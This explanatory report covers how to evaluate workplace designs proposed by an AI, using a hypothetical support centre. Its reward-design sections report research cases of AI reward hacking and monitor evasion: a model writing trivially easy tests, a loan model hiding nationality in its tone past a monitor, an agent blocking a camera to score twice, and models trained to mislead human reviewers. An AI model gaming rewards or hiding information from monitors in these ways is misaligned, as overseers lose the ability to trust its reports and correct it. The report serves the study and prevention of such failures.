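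An index can also fail when nobody games it. Customers who love the product may rate the support highly and also renew. A design that raises ratings without changing how people feel about the product would then do less for renewals than the records suggest. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden causes can even make a design that is harmful in the long term look good in the short term.

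Adding measures to the index makes it harder to game. Clickbait, for example, raises clicks but not the time people spend on the seller's website. However, the AI designer can also search for ways to raise the added measures, so the overseer should keep a few early measures out of the designer's instructions and data, and check whether they change as the index would lead one to expect.

Optimizing an index can work. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a company used one to decide which customers to target, and after the first month the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Targeting on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. But choosing who gets an existing offer leaves less room to game the index than inventing a new scheme does.

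Complete reversals also seem to be uncommon. Most of the workshop's participants said that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and in 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months. But two months is short, and most of these changes were small adjustments to websites and apps. The exceptions look more like the ticket bonus. When Facebook switched off several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. By analogy, the overseer should be most suspicious of early gains from designs that could lower quality.

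### Losing the people who train newcomers

Most of the damage from removing the team leaders could come slowly. Suppose workers trained by a team leader solve 8 problems an hour, while those who never had one solve 6 and don't catch up. A fifth of the staff leave each year, and newcomers replace them. The salaries saved are worth 4% of output.

| Time since removal | Staff hired since then | Average solved per hour | Loss of output |
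|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 7.9 | 1% |
| 1 year | 20% | 7.6 | 5% |
| 3 years | 49% | 7.0 | 12% |

A three-month pilot would show a profit, but the change would start losing money within the year. A surrogate index based on the whole staff's early output would miss this, because most of the harm would come through people the company hasn't hired yet.

The overseer could notice the problem much sooner by looking at newcomers separately. Their output is 25% lower from the start, while the average for all staff has fallen by only 1%. A small pilot would include few newcomers, so she should also ask who taught them and how often they got stuck.

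### A charity's programme in the hands of a government

Some effects depend on who runs a design and how many people it covers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) studied a programme that gave schools an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract. Such teachers cost less than civil servants, and they have a reason to work hard because, in principle, the school renews only good teachers' contracts. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that contract teachers improved learning.

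The researchers randomly assigned 192 state primary schools to three groups of 64. One group got a contract teacher managed by the charity World Vision, one got a contract teacher managed by the government, and one got no extra teacher. Both sets of teachers had the same contracts. After 17 months, test scores had risen by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the government's. The gap was only borderline significant in this analysis, but clearer in another that compared each school with its own past.

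Differences between the teachers explained little of this. Administration may explain some of it, since the government made fewer monitoring visits than the charity and paid its teachers about three months late on average, compared with two for the charity. Scale seems to have mattered too. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and the government eventually agreed to make all 18,000 permanent.

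That agreement didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of those working for the government believed the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those working for the charity. Teachers who expected a permanent job whatever they did had less reason to work hard for a renewal. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political reaction accounts for about half of the gap, though this part of their evidence rests on correlations among about 100 teachers.

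The government could apparently run a version that worked. Scores rose by about half a standard deviation in government schools that combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the committees of parents and staff who oversaw the teacher. Only four schools had this combination, so the figure is very uncertain. The national programme left out the training.

To avoid a similar surprise, the support centre should have its ordinary managers and payroll office run the pilot with their usual resources. Even then, the pilot could miss the political reaction to a permanent bonus. A union might ask for the bonus to be made part of basic pay, and workers who expected to get it anyway would have less reason to respond to it.

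### Gains at other people's expense

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested help with finding work for young, educated job-seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job-seekers who would get help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose who got it within each area.

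Eight months later, job-seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of job-seekers who got no help. If employers have only so many vacancies, helping one applicant get a job leaves fewer for the others. Displacement was worse where jobs were scarce and where job-seekers competed mainly with other educated workers, which fits this explanation. The programme had very little net benefit, although a trial within one town would have made it look successful.

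The support centre could vary the share of workers with the bonus in the same way. If the bonus only moves easy tickets to the workers who have it, as in the earlier example, the teams' results might look like this:

| Share of the team with the bonus | Tickets an hour, with bonus | Tickets an hour, without | Team average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | 8 |
| 25% | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 8 |
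| 75% | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 8 | – | 8 |

In every mixed team, workers with the bonus beat their colleagues by 4 tickets an hour, but the team average never changes.

Once everyone has the bonus, the result could be worse than no gain. In a mixed team, somebody without the bonus still takes the hard tickets. If all 1,000 workers compete for the easy ones in a single queue, each might spend 5% of the day searching for them, which would cut the average to 7.6. The hard tickets would also wait longest. Piloting the bonus in whole teams would reveal part of this, but not if each team has its own share of tickets during the pilot and the company returns to a single queue afterwards.

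### The first places to try a design

Pilots usually start where people want them. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) measured how much this can matter, using 111 randomized trials of a programme from the company Opower, covering 8.6 million American households. The programme posts reports to households that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save.

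In the first ten trials, the reports cut electricity use by about 1.7%, compared with an average of 1.26% in the next 101. Adjusting for differences such as electric heating and house size didn't improve the predictions based on the first ten trials. Those predictions were too high by 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method, a third to a half of the true effect. In a national programme, the error would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

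Each early trial accurately measured the programme's effect on its own households. But electricity companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Companies also tended to start with heavy users, who have more to save, and added other customers later. For-profit companies mostly joined later, and their customers responded less. Repeating the trial in ten places did not remove this bias, because all ten were chosen for similar reasons.

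Medicine has the same problem. Allcott describes two trials of an operation on the neck arteries. The trials admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards, but death rates were higher at hospitals outside the trials.

In the support centre, the manager most likely to volunteer for the ticket bonus is the one who believes in it. She may explain it well and notice early when somebody abuses it. Randomizing among her teams would give a fair estimate of the bonus's effect in her department, but a poor guide to its effect under a manager who announces it in one email. If the company can't choose pilot teams at random from the whole centre, it should repeat the pilot under a reluctant manager before forecasting the total gain. Starting with the keenest managers can make sense because, as Allcott points out, it puts a new programme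 where it does the most good, but the company shouldn't assume that everyone else will respond equally well.

### Keeping some teams on the old arrangement

After adopting a design, the company can leave a randomly chosen group on the old arrangement and continue comparing the two groups. Opower's programmes do this routinely, because it is easy not to mail reports to some households. *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2012) uses these programmes to study whether energy savings persist after the reports stop. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few can show whether a platform's early measures are reliable.

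The retained group needn't be half the centre. In the earlier pilot, the smallest difference the company was likely to detect was 0.53 tickets an hour. That rises to about 0.61 if only ten of the 40 teams stay on the old arrangement, and to 0.74 if six do. Ten seems a reasonable compromise, since 750 workers then get the new design.

What to measure, and for how long, depends on how the design could fail. The measurement periods below are rough minimums for the invented support centre.

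| Proposal | What to measure | How long | Who stays on the old arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ticket bonus | Contract renewals, age of the oldest unsolved tickets, resignations | 15 months, so that every yearly contract comes up for renewal | Ten random teams with the old pay |
| (b) Leaner routing | Waiting times including the slowest tenth, working speed after busy weeks, sick leave | 6 months, including the busiest season | Ten random teams with their own queue and a random share of tickets |
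| (c) No team leaders | Problems solved by newcomers, resignations, cases that reach managers | 2 years or more | Ten random teams that keep their leaders |

To compare renewals, the centre has to always send each customer's tickets to the same group of teams. For proposal (c), it should also randomly assign new recruits to teams with or without leaders. Analysts should count anyone who resigns or changes teams in the group where they started. Otherwise, a scheme that drives out struggling workers would appear to have improved everyone's performance.

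Comparison with a retained group can't detect harm that also reaches that group, whether through a shared ticket queue, a strike or a bad reputation with customers. The French researchers could see displacement because some entire areas had no programme. A company with several support centres could likewise leave some unchanged, but a company with one centre can only compare it with its own past, which is much weaker evidence.

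Keeping a group back also means that 250 people miss out if the design is good, and that somebody has to maintain two sets of rules. Revisions by the AI designer would make the comparison harder to interpret, so the company could freeze the bonus rule for the full 15 months, or at least record the date of each change and run a separate randomized test of every major revision.

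## Rewarding the AI designer for results or for approval

A company that has measured a design's results can also use them as the score, or reward, for training the AI designer by reinforcement learning. The AI then learns to do whatever raises the reward, even if that differs from what the company wanted.

### Feedback from a real workplace

Real results arrive slowly. The support centre could score about four designs a year with 12-week pilots, and comparing contract renewals takes 15 months. By contrast, the network in DeepMind's investment game trained on about ten million simulated games.

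The results are also noisy. Suppose one bonus scheme would raise output by 0.3 tickets an hour and another by 0.1. If the company tested each in a separate pilot, with 20 teams on the scheme and 20 without it, the worse scheme would show the larger gain about 23% of the time.

The design can also affect the people who produce the results. If the AI designer is rewarded for the average score in a staff satisfaction survey, it can raise that score with a better rota, or with one that makes the least satisfied workers resign.

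David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), in tests that included simulated content recommendation. A recommender can improve its score by learning what its users like, but also by changing their interests or driving some of them away. The researchers found that a change in the training method could bring out the second behaviour. When they added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how a system learns according to how well it performs, strong meta-learners raised their scores by changing their users. In simpler tests, the researchers could prevent such behaviour by rotating the learning systems among several environments, so that no system benefited from changes it had caused.

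By analogy, a company could create the same incentive by accident. It might run several versions of an AI designer in different departments and keep the version whose department had the best year-end figures. That would favour versions that change the workforce to suit the figures, even if nobody trained them to do so.

### Three possible rewards

The company has three main ways to score a proposal:

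- **Realized outcomes.** The company adopts the design, workers respond, and the AI's reward is the result on the dashboard.
- **Simulated outcomes.** Simulated participants respond instead, and the reward is the result in the simulation, which may take only minutes.
- **The overseer's judgement.** The overseer reads the proposal and forecasts how much good it would do. Her forecast is the reward, and nobody has to work under the design first.

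The invented figures below show how each kind of reward can go wrong. All are percentage changes in the number of problems solved or, for the dashboard, the number of tickets closed.

| Proposal | True effect | Dashboard | Simulation | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return reopened tickets, unpaid, to whoever closed them | +4 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Close every ticket after one reply | −5 | +20 | −3 | −6 |
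| Offer voluntary mentoring | +1 | +1 | +9 | +2 |
| Reorganize the teams, with a persuasive case and a hidden flaw | −2 | −2 | +1 | +7 |

Returning reopened tickets is the best proposal, but it doesn't earn the highest reward under any of the three methods. Training on the dashboard teaches the AI to close tickets early. Training on the simulation teaches it to propose mentoring, because simulated workers are too willing to join. Training on the overseer's forecasts teaches it to write persuasive proposals for reorganization.

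The company could correct the dashboard by subtracting reopened tickets, but the AI might then find another weakness. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worries about this continuing across a whole society. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, but much less well for the underlying goals, such as preventing crime. He expects this gap to grow as AI systems improve, partly because people will rely on similar systems to tell them how things are going. There may be no single moment when everyone recognizes that something has gone wrong. Campbell described how measures corrupt the work they monitor, and Christiano adds that pressure on the measure will increase as the AI gets better at optimizing. His worry also applies to an overseer's approval, since persuading someone is easier to measure than helping her find the truth.

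### The case for supervising the process

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the AI research organization Ought argue for judging an AI's work by its reasoning. They point out that people already trust some things before seeing results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes do so.

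Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to prefer process supervision. It can work where outcome data is expensive or impossible to get, such as in policy, governance and the decisions of institutions. It also gives the AI no outcome measure to game. They describe an AI that advises a business on hiring and product launches. Under outcome supervision, it would learn from the company's later returns, whereas process supervision would teach it to recommend what looks good in advance to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help her examine each option. A compromise would use a forecast of long-term results only to choose among options she already considers about equally good.

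The main technique is to divide a long task into short ones that people can check separately. For the ticket bonus, the AI might first list every way to earn the bonus without solving a problem, then estimate the cost, then draft the rules. An overseer can check the list and the cost estimate fairly well. But dividing the task doesn't remove the need to forecast how 1,000 people will respond.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge that training directly on a result will almost always produce better scores on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A company that supervises the process instead must therefore be willing to accept worse scores on the metrics it tracks.

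### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Google DeepMind that bases rewards on an overseer's foresight instead of later results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step earns a reward only for itself. The overseer makes the approval non-myopic by considering the future when she scores each step.

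In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI in situation s learns to choose the action a with the highest

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

Under MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens after the step can change its reward.

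Suppose the AI designer first proposes how to measure the support centre's success, then designs a bonus that the company scores by that measure.

| Measure proposed in step 1 | Overseer's score for the measure | Score of the best bonus in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that customers don't report again | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Tickets closed | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Under ordinary training, the AI learns to propose counting closed tickets, because that makes the second step easy. Under MONA, it learns to propose the better measure, because that proposal scores 0.8 rather than 0.6 and the second step's score doesn't count towards the first. This works even if the overseer doesn't realize that anyone could exploit the weaker measure, as long as she prefers the better one.

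### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small experiments. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, such as tests that all had the same answer. It earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

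The second experiment is closer to office work. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh woman's finances favourably and questioned identical finances when the applicant was English. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

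The third was a simple grid game in which a program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected this. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to put one block in front of the camera and score twice. MONA prevented this. When the researchers added large errors to the approval scores, the fully short-sighted program became less reliable at the task. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without the cheating.

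The researchers also tried basing approval on outcomes. In the loan task, instead of judging the rewritten application, they passed it to a fixed copy of the model for a decision and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the text, even though its training was still short-sighted.

The support centre should therefore be careful about using simulations or pilots to set the approval score. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe: an overseer's own prediction, predictions by a more powerful forecaster such as a prediction market, simulated outcomes, and real outcomes. Using real outcomes would make MONA the same as ordinary training. The company can still use a pilot to decide whether to adopt a bonus, as long as it doesn't add the result to the AI's reward.

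### What the method costs

An AI trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. AlphaGo probably wouldn't have learned it under MONA, because no human overseer would have approved of it. An AI designer trained this way would likewise seldom propose a good reorganization that its overseer couldn't understand. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of that time and recommended better monitoring first.

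MONA also doesn't help when an AI can earn a high reward for a bad action in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues proved that it removes the incentive to influence later situations and rewards, but the AI still has an incentive to influence the current approval. They recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. This seriously limits MONA's use for workplace designs, because a complete bonus scheme and its supporting arguments may be a single step. If the overseer had scored "tickets closed" above the better measure, the AI would have learned from MONA training to propose "tickets closed".

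Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) discusses an earlier version of the same idea, as described by Holden Karnofsky. Byrnes agrees that it solves a narrow problem, in which training repeatedly rewards an AI for harmful actions that nobody noticed. But he expects this kind of training to greatly reduce an AI's abilities, perhaps so much that a powerful AI could do nothing significant.

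His main reason is that the auditor checking a step knows less about the project than the AI that has been working on it. For example, an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor would have to know a great deal about the design to prefer it to a thousand similar questions. The AI won't make up for her ignorance, because it is rewarded only for how the step looks to her.

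Requests for information cause a related problem. An AI might ask to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it is unsure, so training rewards requests that seem useful to her. At the support centre, the AI designer might learn to ask for whichever staff survey sounds most thorough.

Byrnes bases these conclusions on his expectation that advanced AI will learn somewhat like a human brain does during its lifetime, and he warns that they might not apply to language models. His objection is also weaker for an AI that designs than for one that carries out a project alone. A company has to persuade its managers before it adopts a new structure, so it already loses some good ideas that they can't understand. An overseer who has worked at the support centre may also know things about it that the AI doesn't, though this helps her less when she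 judges a routing plan that the AI based on a year of tickets.

### Whether experts can judge a proposal in advance

MONA depends on how well people and AI systems can judge proposals before anyone tries them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals. The results apply to the support centre only by analogy, because the proposals were not organizational designs.

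Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about.

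Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements with a clear difference in score, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that experts would match the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it in 60%. The others did about as well as chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

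The models had particular trouble comparing proposals written in answer to the same question. They focused on how well each proposal answered it, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on average, though over only 18 pairs. The same situation arises when an overseer asks an AI to choose between two bonus schemes written for the same request. She could leave out the request and show the schemes in both orders, since the order alone changed some models' estimates by up to 25 points.

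The 77% shows how often experts agreed with one another, which is not a direct measure of foresight because they could all have been wrong about which research would succeed. They also worked quickly, with 90 minutes for every 15 proposals before the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The support centre's overseer could spend a week on one scheme, but the company would have to record her forecasts and compare them with pilot results to find out whether the extra time helps. In the Indian factory trial, even the researchers and consultants overestimated how much of the improvement would fade.

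### Proposals that persuade without working

An AI trained for approval can learn to write better arguments instead of better designs. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers people published in the same fields. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. The reviewers could still see the difference, but training on their approval might teach an AI to hide it.

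Training an AI on human approval can make people worse at judging its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models this way and gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers. The models became more convincing without becoming more accurate, and people accepted wrong answers more often.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why the errors that remain after training on reviewers' approval would be hard to find. Suppose an AI designer's proposals contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training removes 76 of those and none of the other 20. The proposals now contain only 24 errors, but the same reviewers would miss 20 of them, or 83%, in another review.

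Using an AI as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what one would expect from training against such a grader.

### Predictions, rivals and critics

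One precaution is to make the AI designer state predictions that somebody can check later. With the ticket bonus, it might give a 70% chance that the bonus teams solve at least 0.5 more problems an hour after 12 weeks, and a 20% chance that reopened tickets rise by 5 percentage points. The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If the AI gives ten predictions a 90% chance and only five come true, its average score is 0.41. It would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% each time. Predictions about the first few weeks, such as how many teams will follow the new rule, give the overseer a track record long before the final results arrive.

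*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a similar test in biology, in which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked its model how likely each experiment was to support a hypothesis. The support centre could test its AI designer on old pilots that never became public.

But rewarding the designer for accurate predictions would put real outcomes back into its training. The designer could then earn good scores by proposing trivial changes with predictable effects, or by adding rules that force the predicted number. The company could instead keep the scores out of training and use them to decide how much to trust the AI's next forecast. It could also have a separate model make the predictions.

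Asking for rival proposals helps because it gives the overseer real alternatives to compare, but her preference may be unreliable when the proposals are close. In the *TASTE* data, for proposals on different questions, agreement with confident judgements was 64% when scores out of five differed by at least one point and 79% when they differed by at least two. If two bonus schemes score about the same, she should treat them as tied and, if possible, test both.

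Dividing a proposal into separate claims makes it easier to check, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that evidence for different claims may share the same mistake. If three independent checks would each miss a flaw 20% of the time, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they all rely on a ticket log that leaves out reopened tickets, the chance that all three miss it could still be 20%. The overseer should therefore ask what data each check used before counting how many the proposal passed.

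A critic, whether a person or another AI, can find contradictions and doubtful assumptions by reading the proposal alone, but it needs the raw ticket log to discover, for example, that a third of the "solved" tickets came back within a week. An AI critic rewarded for persuading the overseer could mislead her too, so it should have to identify the tickets behind each objection and let her repeat the count.

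## Approving, staging and reversing an organizational change

After checking a proposal's claims, the overseer must still decide who has to approve it, how fast to introduce it and how to withdraw it if it goes wrong. Chemical plants and nuclear sites have formal procedures for these decisions, known as management of organizational change, because a badly planned reorganization there can kill people. These procedures cover changes designed by people, at sites far more dangerous than a support centre, so they apply only by analogy to a bonus scheme designed by an AI.

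### A reorganization and a fire

On 21 September 1992, workers at the Hickson & Welch chemical factory in Castleford, England, were removing sludge from a distillation vessel that nobody had cleaned in 30 years. The area manager had ordered steam heating to soften the sludge. A jet of flame shot out of the vessel, cut through a control building and struck an office block 55 metres away, killing five people.

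Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reported in *The fire at Hickson & Welch Ltd* (1994) that the steam had set off a runaway reaction in the sludge. Nobody had tested the sludge, which the manager mistook for a stable tar, and the thermometer was measuring the air above it. HSE concluded that a proper hazard assessment could have prevented the accident.

The company had reorganized its management in August 1991. It abolished the posts of the plant managers, who had each run small production teams, and appointed senior operatives as team leaders. The area manager now had more than 70 people under him and also had to organize maintenance, previously another department's job. Some area managers had told senior management about their problems, and records showed that they were missing their targets for safety inspections, reportedly for lack of time.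 In this part of the factory, the team leaders had started only two weeks before the fire. The team leader who issued the work permits on the day of the fire had not worked on the plant for ten years.

It is hard to say how much difference the reorganization made. The area manager had worked at the factory for over 30 years and had once managed that same plant. The inquest jury's list of 13 contributory factors included poor communication between operatives and management, but not the reorganization. A summary by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, does list poor management of the reorganization as one of several root causes, along with inadequate training and the position of the buildings. A manager with less to do, or a team leader who knew the plant better, might have asked for a test of the sludge. Like that reorganization, proposal (c) at the support centre would remove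 a layer of management and give its work to people who already have jobs.

### Finding someone for every task

HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003) uses the fire as a warning and sets out three steps for employers. In the first step, getting organized, a senior manager takes responsibility for the safety of the change, staff take part in decisions from an early stage, and independent experts challenge the plan. HSE also warns against making too many changes at once.

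The employer then assesses the risks, beginning with what HSE calls mapping. Somebody lists everyone the change affects and every task they do, including paperwork and emergency duties, with the time and skills each task needs. They then look for a person in the new structure to do each task, and add up the workloads. For proposal (c), part of the map might look like this:

| What a team leader does | Hours a week | Who would do it afterwards |
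|---|---|---|
| Answers workers' questions | 12 | Manager |
| Approves unusual refunds | 4 | Manager |
| Coaches newcomers | 10 | Nobody |
| Notices tickets closed too early | Not recorded | Nobody |

If each manager has ten team leaders, she would inherit 160 hours of work a week, and two important jobs would disappear. The company would need the team leaders' help to draw up this map, whether or not the law requires it to consult them, because, as HSE points out, staff know things about how they actually work that nobody has written down.

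The employer should also test the new structure against emergencies, since staffing that is adequate on an ordinary day may be too thin in an emergency. *Organisational Change* (Braben and Morris, 2019) describes a chemical factory on England's Humber estuary that planned to merge two operators' jobs. Staff and managers supported the plan, and it looked workable while the plant was running steadily. But a review of the tasks found situations in which one operator would have to work in two areas at once, and the factory dropped the merger. The support centre could similarly test whether its new structure would cope with a Monday when a faulty product update doubles the number of tickets and a manager is away.

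In the last step, the employer introduces the change in phases and monitors it. Workloads usually rise during the transition, even when the aim is to cut jobs, because people need time for training and handovers. HSE advises employers to complete the safety measures identified in the risk assessment before reducing staff.

HSE prefers to monitor leading indicators, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, which can show that a risk is growing before there is an accident. Measurement has to begin before the change so that there is something to compare the new figures with. The support centre could start counting unanswered requests for help three months before it removes any team leaders. HSE also recommends planning further reviews, such as six months to a year after the change, and being ready to reverse the decision "however uncomfortable this might be".

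### The rules for nuclear sites

Licence Condition 36 of the site licence legally requires operators of British nuclear sites to control any change to their organizational structure or resources that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces this condition.

Each operator keeps a baseline, a record of the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs for nuclear safety. The Safety Directors Forum's industry guide, *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), recommends that the baseline describe a fully capable organization, not just the minimum for safe operation. ONR's guide *LC 36* tells inspectors to confirm that the people in these posts can realistically do the work, not just that their names are on an organization chart.

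The operator classifies each proposed change by how much harm it could do if someone planned it badly or carried it out badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives example categories:

| Category | Possible loss of nuclear safety | Example | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major | Outsourcing an important safety function on a large scale | Must agree first |
| 2 | Significant | Changing a whole department | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can insist on agreeing first |
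| 3 | Minor | Making a team slightly smaller | Can inspect the operator's register of changes |
| 4 | Negligible | Moving staff after a project ends | Can inspect the register |

The operator classifies a change without counting any precautions it plans to take. By the same rule, an AI designer couldn't lower the category of proposal (c) by promising an excellent training programme to replace the team leaders' coaching. If a change is on the border between two categories, ONR expects the operator to choose the higher one.

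For anything above Category 4, the operator writes a justification, which normally includes the reasons for the change, a risk assessment and an implementation plan. Someone independent checks the category and, for the more serious changes, the whole justification. If a long time passes between approval and implementation, the operator has to check that the justification is still valid, because other changes may have affected it. The plan may include hold points, where the change must stop until it has met stated conditions and someone has signed it off. ONR can also order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume, though ONR expects to use this power rarely. When the change is complete, the operator reviews whether it achieved its aims.

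ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones that each get little scrutiny. If the support centre removed one team leader a week for 40 weeks, each removal might look like a minor change to a single team. ONR expects operators to group linked changes under one proposal, assess their combined risk, and regularly review the cumulative effect of all their changes.

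### Keeping enough expertise to judge the AI

Both regulators expect an organization that contracts out safety work to remain an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to specify the work, supervise it and judge whether the result is good enough. *Organisational Change Management* (Tait and Whitehead, 2017) describes a case at the Paks nuclear power station in Hungary, which had hired a contractor to clean its fuel. The staff who ran the reactor did not review or approve the cleaning procedures. In 2003, 30 fuel assemblies overheated in the cleaning tank and were seriously damaged.

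A support centre that uses an AI to design its processes should employ people who can define a problem without the AI's help, build a simple queueing model to check the AI's model, and recognize a rota that nobody could work. They should also be able to reject a proposal and keep the centre running without it. A second AI can help them check the first one's work, but somebody still has to judge the second AI's advice.

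This expertise may fade once an AI does most of the designing. HSE warns of the same problem with contractors: a company can become dependent on them as its own staff lose their skills. To prevent this, the support centre could have its staff design one change in ten themselves. It could also occasionally put a deliberate error into a proposal to see whether the reviewers find it. Proposal (c) would make the problem worse, because the team leaders are probably among those best able to tell whether a design will work.

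### When an AI proposes hundreds of small changes a week

The procedures at nuclear and chemical sites suit proposals that take people days or weeks to write. An AI designer might produce 200 a week. Reading them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, and any of the 19,900 pairs of changes might affect each other. An overseer with this workload would probably start approving proposals without reading them.

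Small changes can also add up to a large one. Suppose staff have ten minutes to handle a ticket, and each of 50 weekly changes cuts the current limit by 1%. No cut is longer than six seconds, but together they reduce the limit to about six minutes. Each change would look harmless compared with the previous week's rule, so the overseer should compare the current rules with a fixed baseline.

If training rewards the AI designer for getting approval, and small changes get approval more easily, the designer could learn to divide large changes into small ones without anyone intending this.

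One solution is to approve a limited range of changes in advance. Licence Condition 36 already works a little like this. ONR can approve an operator's procedure for managing change, and the operator then makes most minor changes without asking, while ONR inspects a sample. For ticket routing, the overseer might let the AI designer act alone within these limits:

- It moves tickets only between teams that have the training to handle them.
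- A desk that can handle 10 tickets an hour gets no more than 8.5, which keeps the average time to a solution at or below 40 minutes in the simple queueing model.
- No team's share of the tickets moves more than 10% from the approved baseline.
- Pay, breaks, working hours and discipline stay as they are.
- The software records every change and can restore the old settings.

Any change outside the limits needs ordinary approval. Before agreeing to the limits, the overseer should work out the worst combination of changes they allow, even if the AI designer seems unlikely to choose it. She should also limit how often the rules change, perhaps to one batch a week, so that she can trace problems to their causes. Braben and Morris's factory monitors how many staff are going through a change at any time, because too much change at once can leave gaps in experience. The permission could expire after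 six months, which would force the company to reconsider the limits.

### The cost of caution

An ordinary firm could object that this is much too slow. A support centre can't cause a nuclear accident, and its competitors won't wait 20 working days to try a new idea. Delay can also do harm. The Safety Directors Forum guide notes that very slow changes add to staff stress, and Braben and Morris's risk assessment covers the dangers of leaving things as they are.

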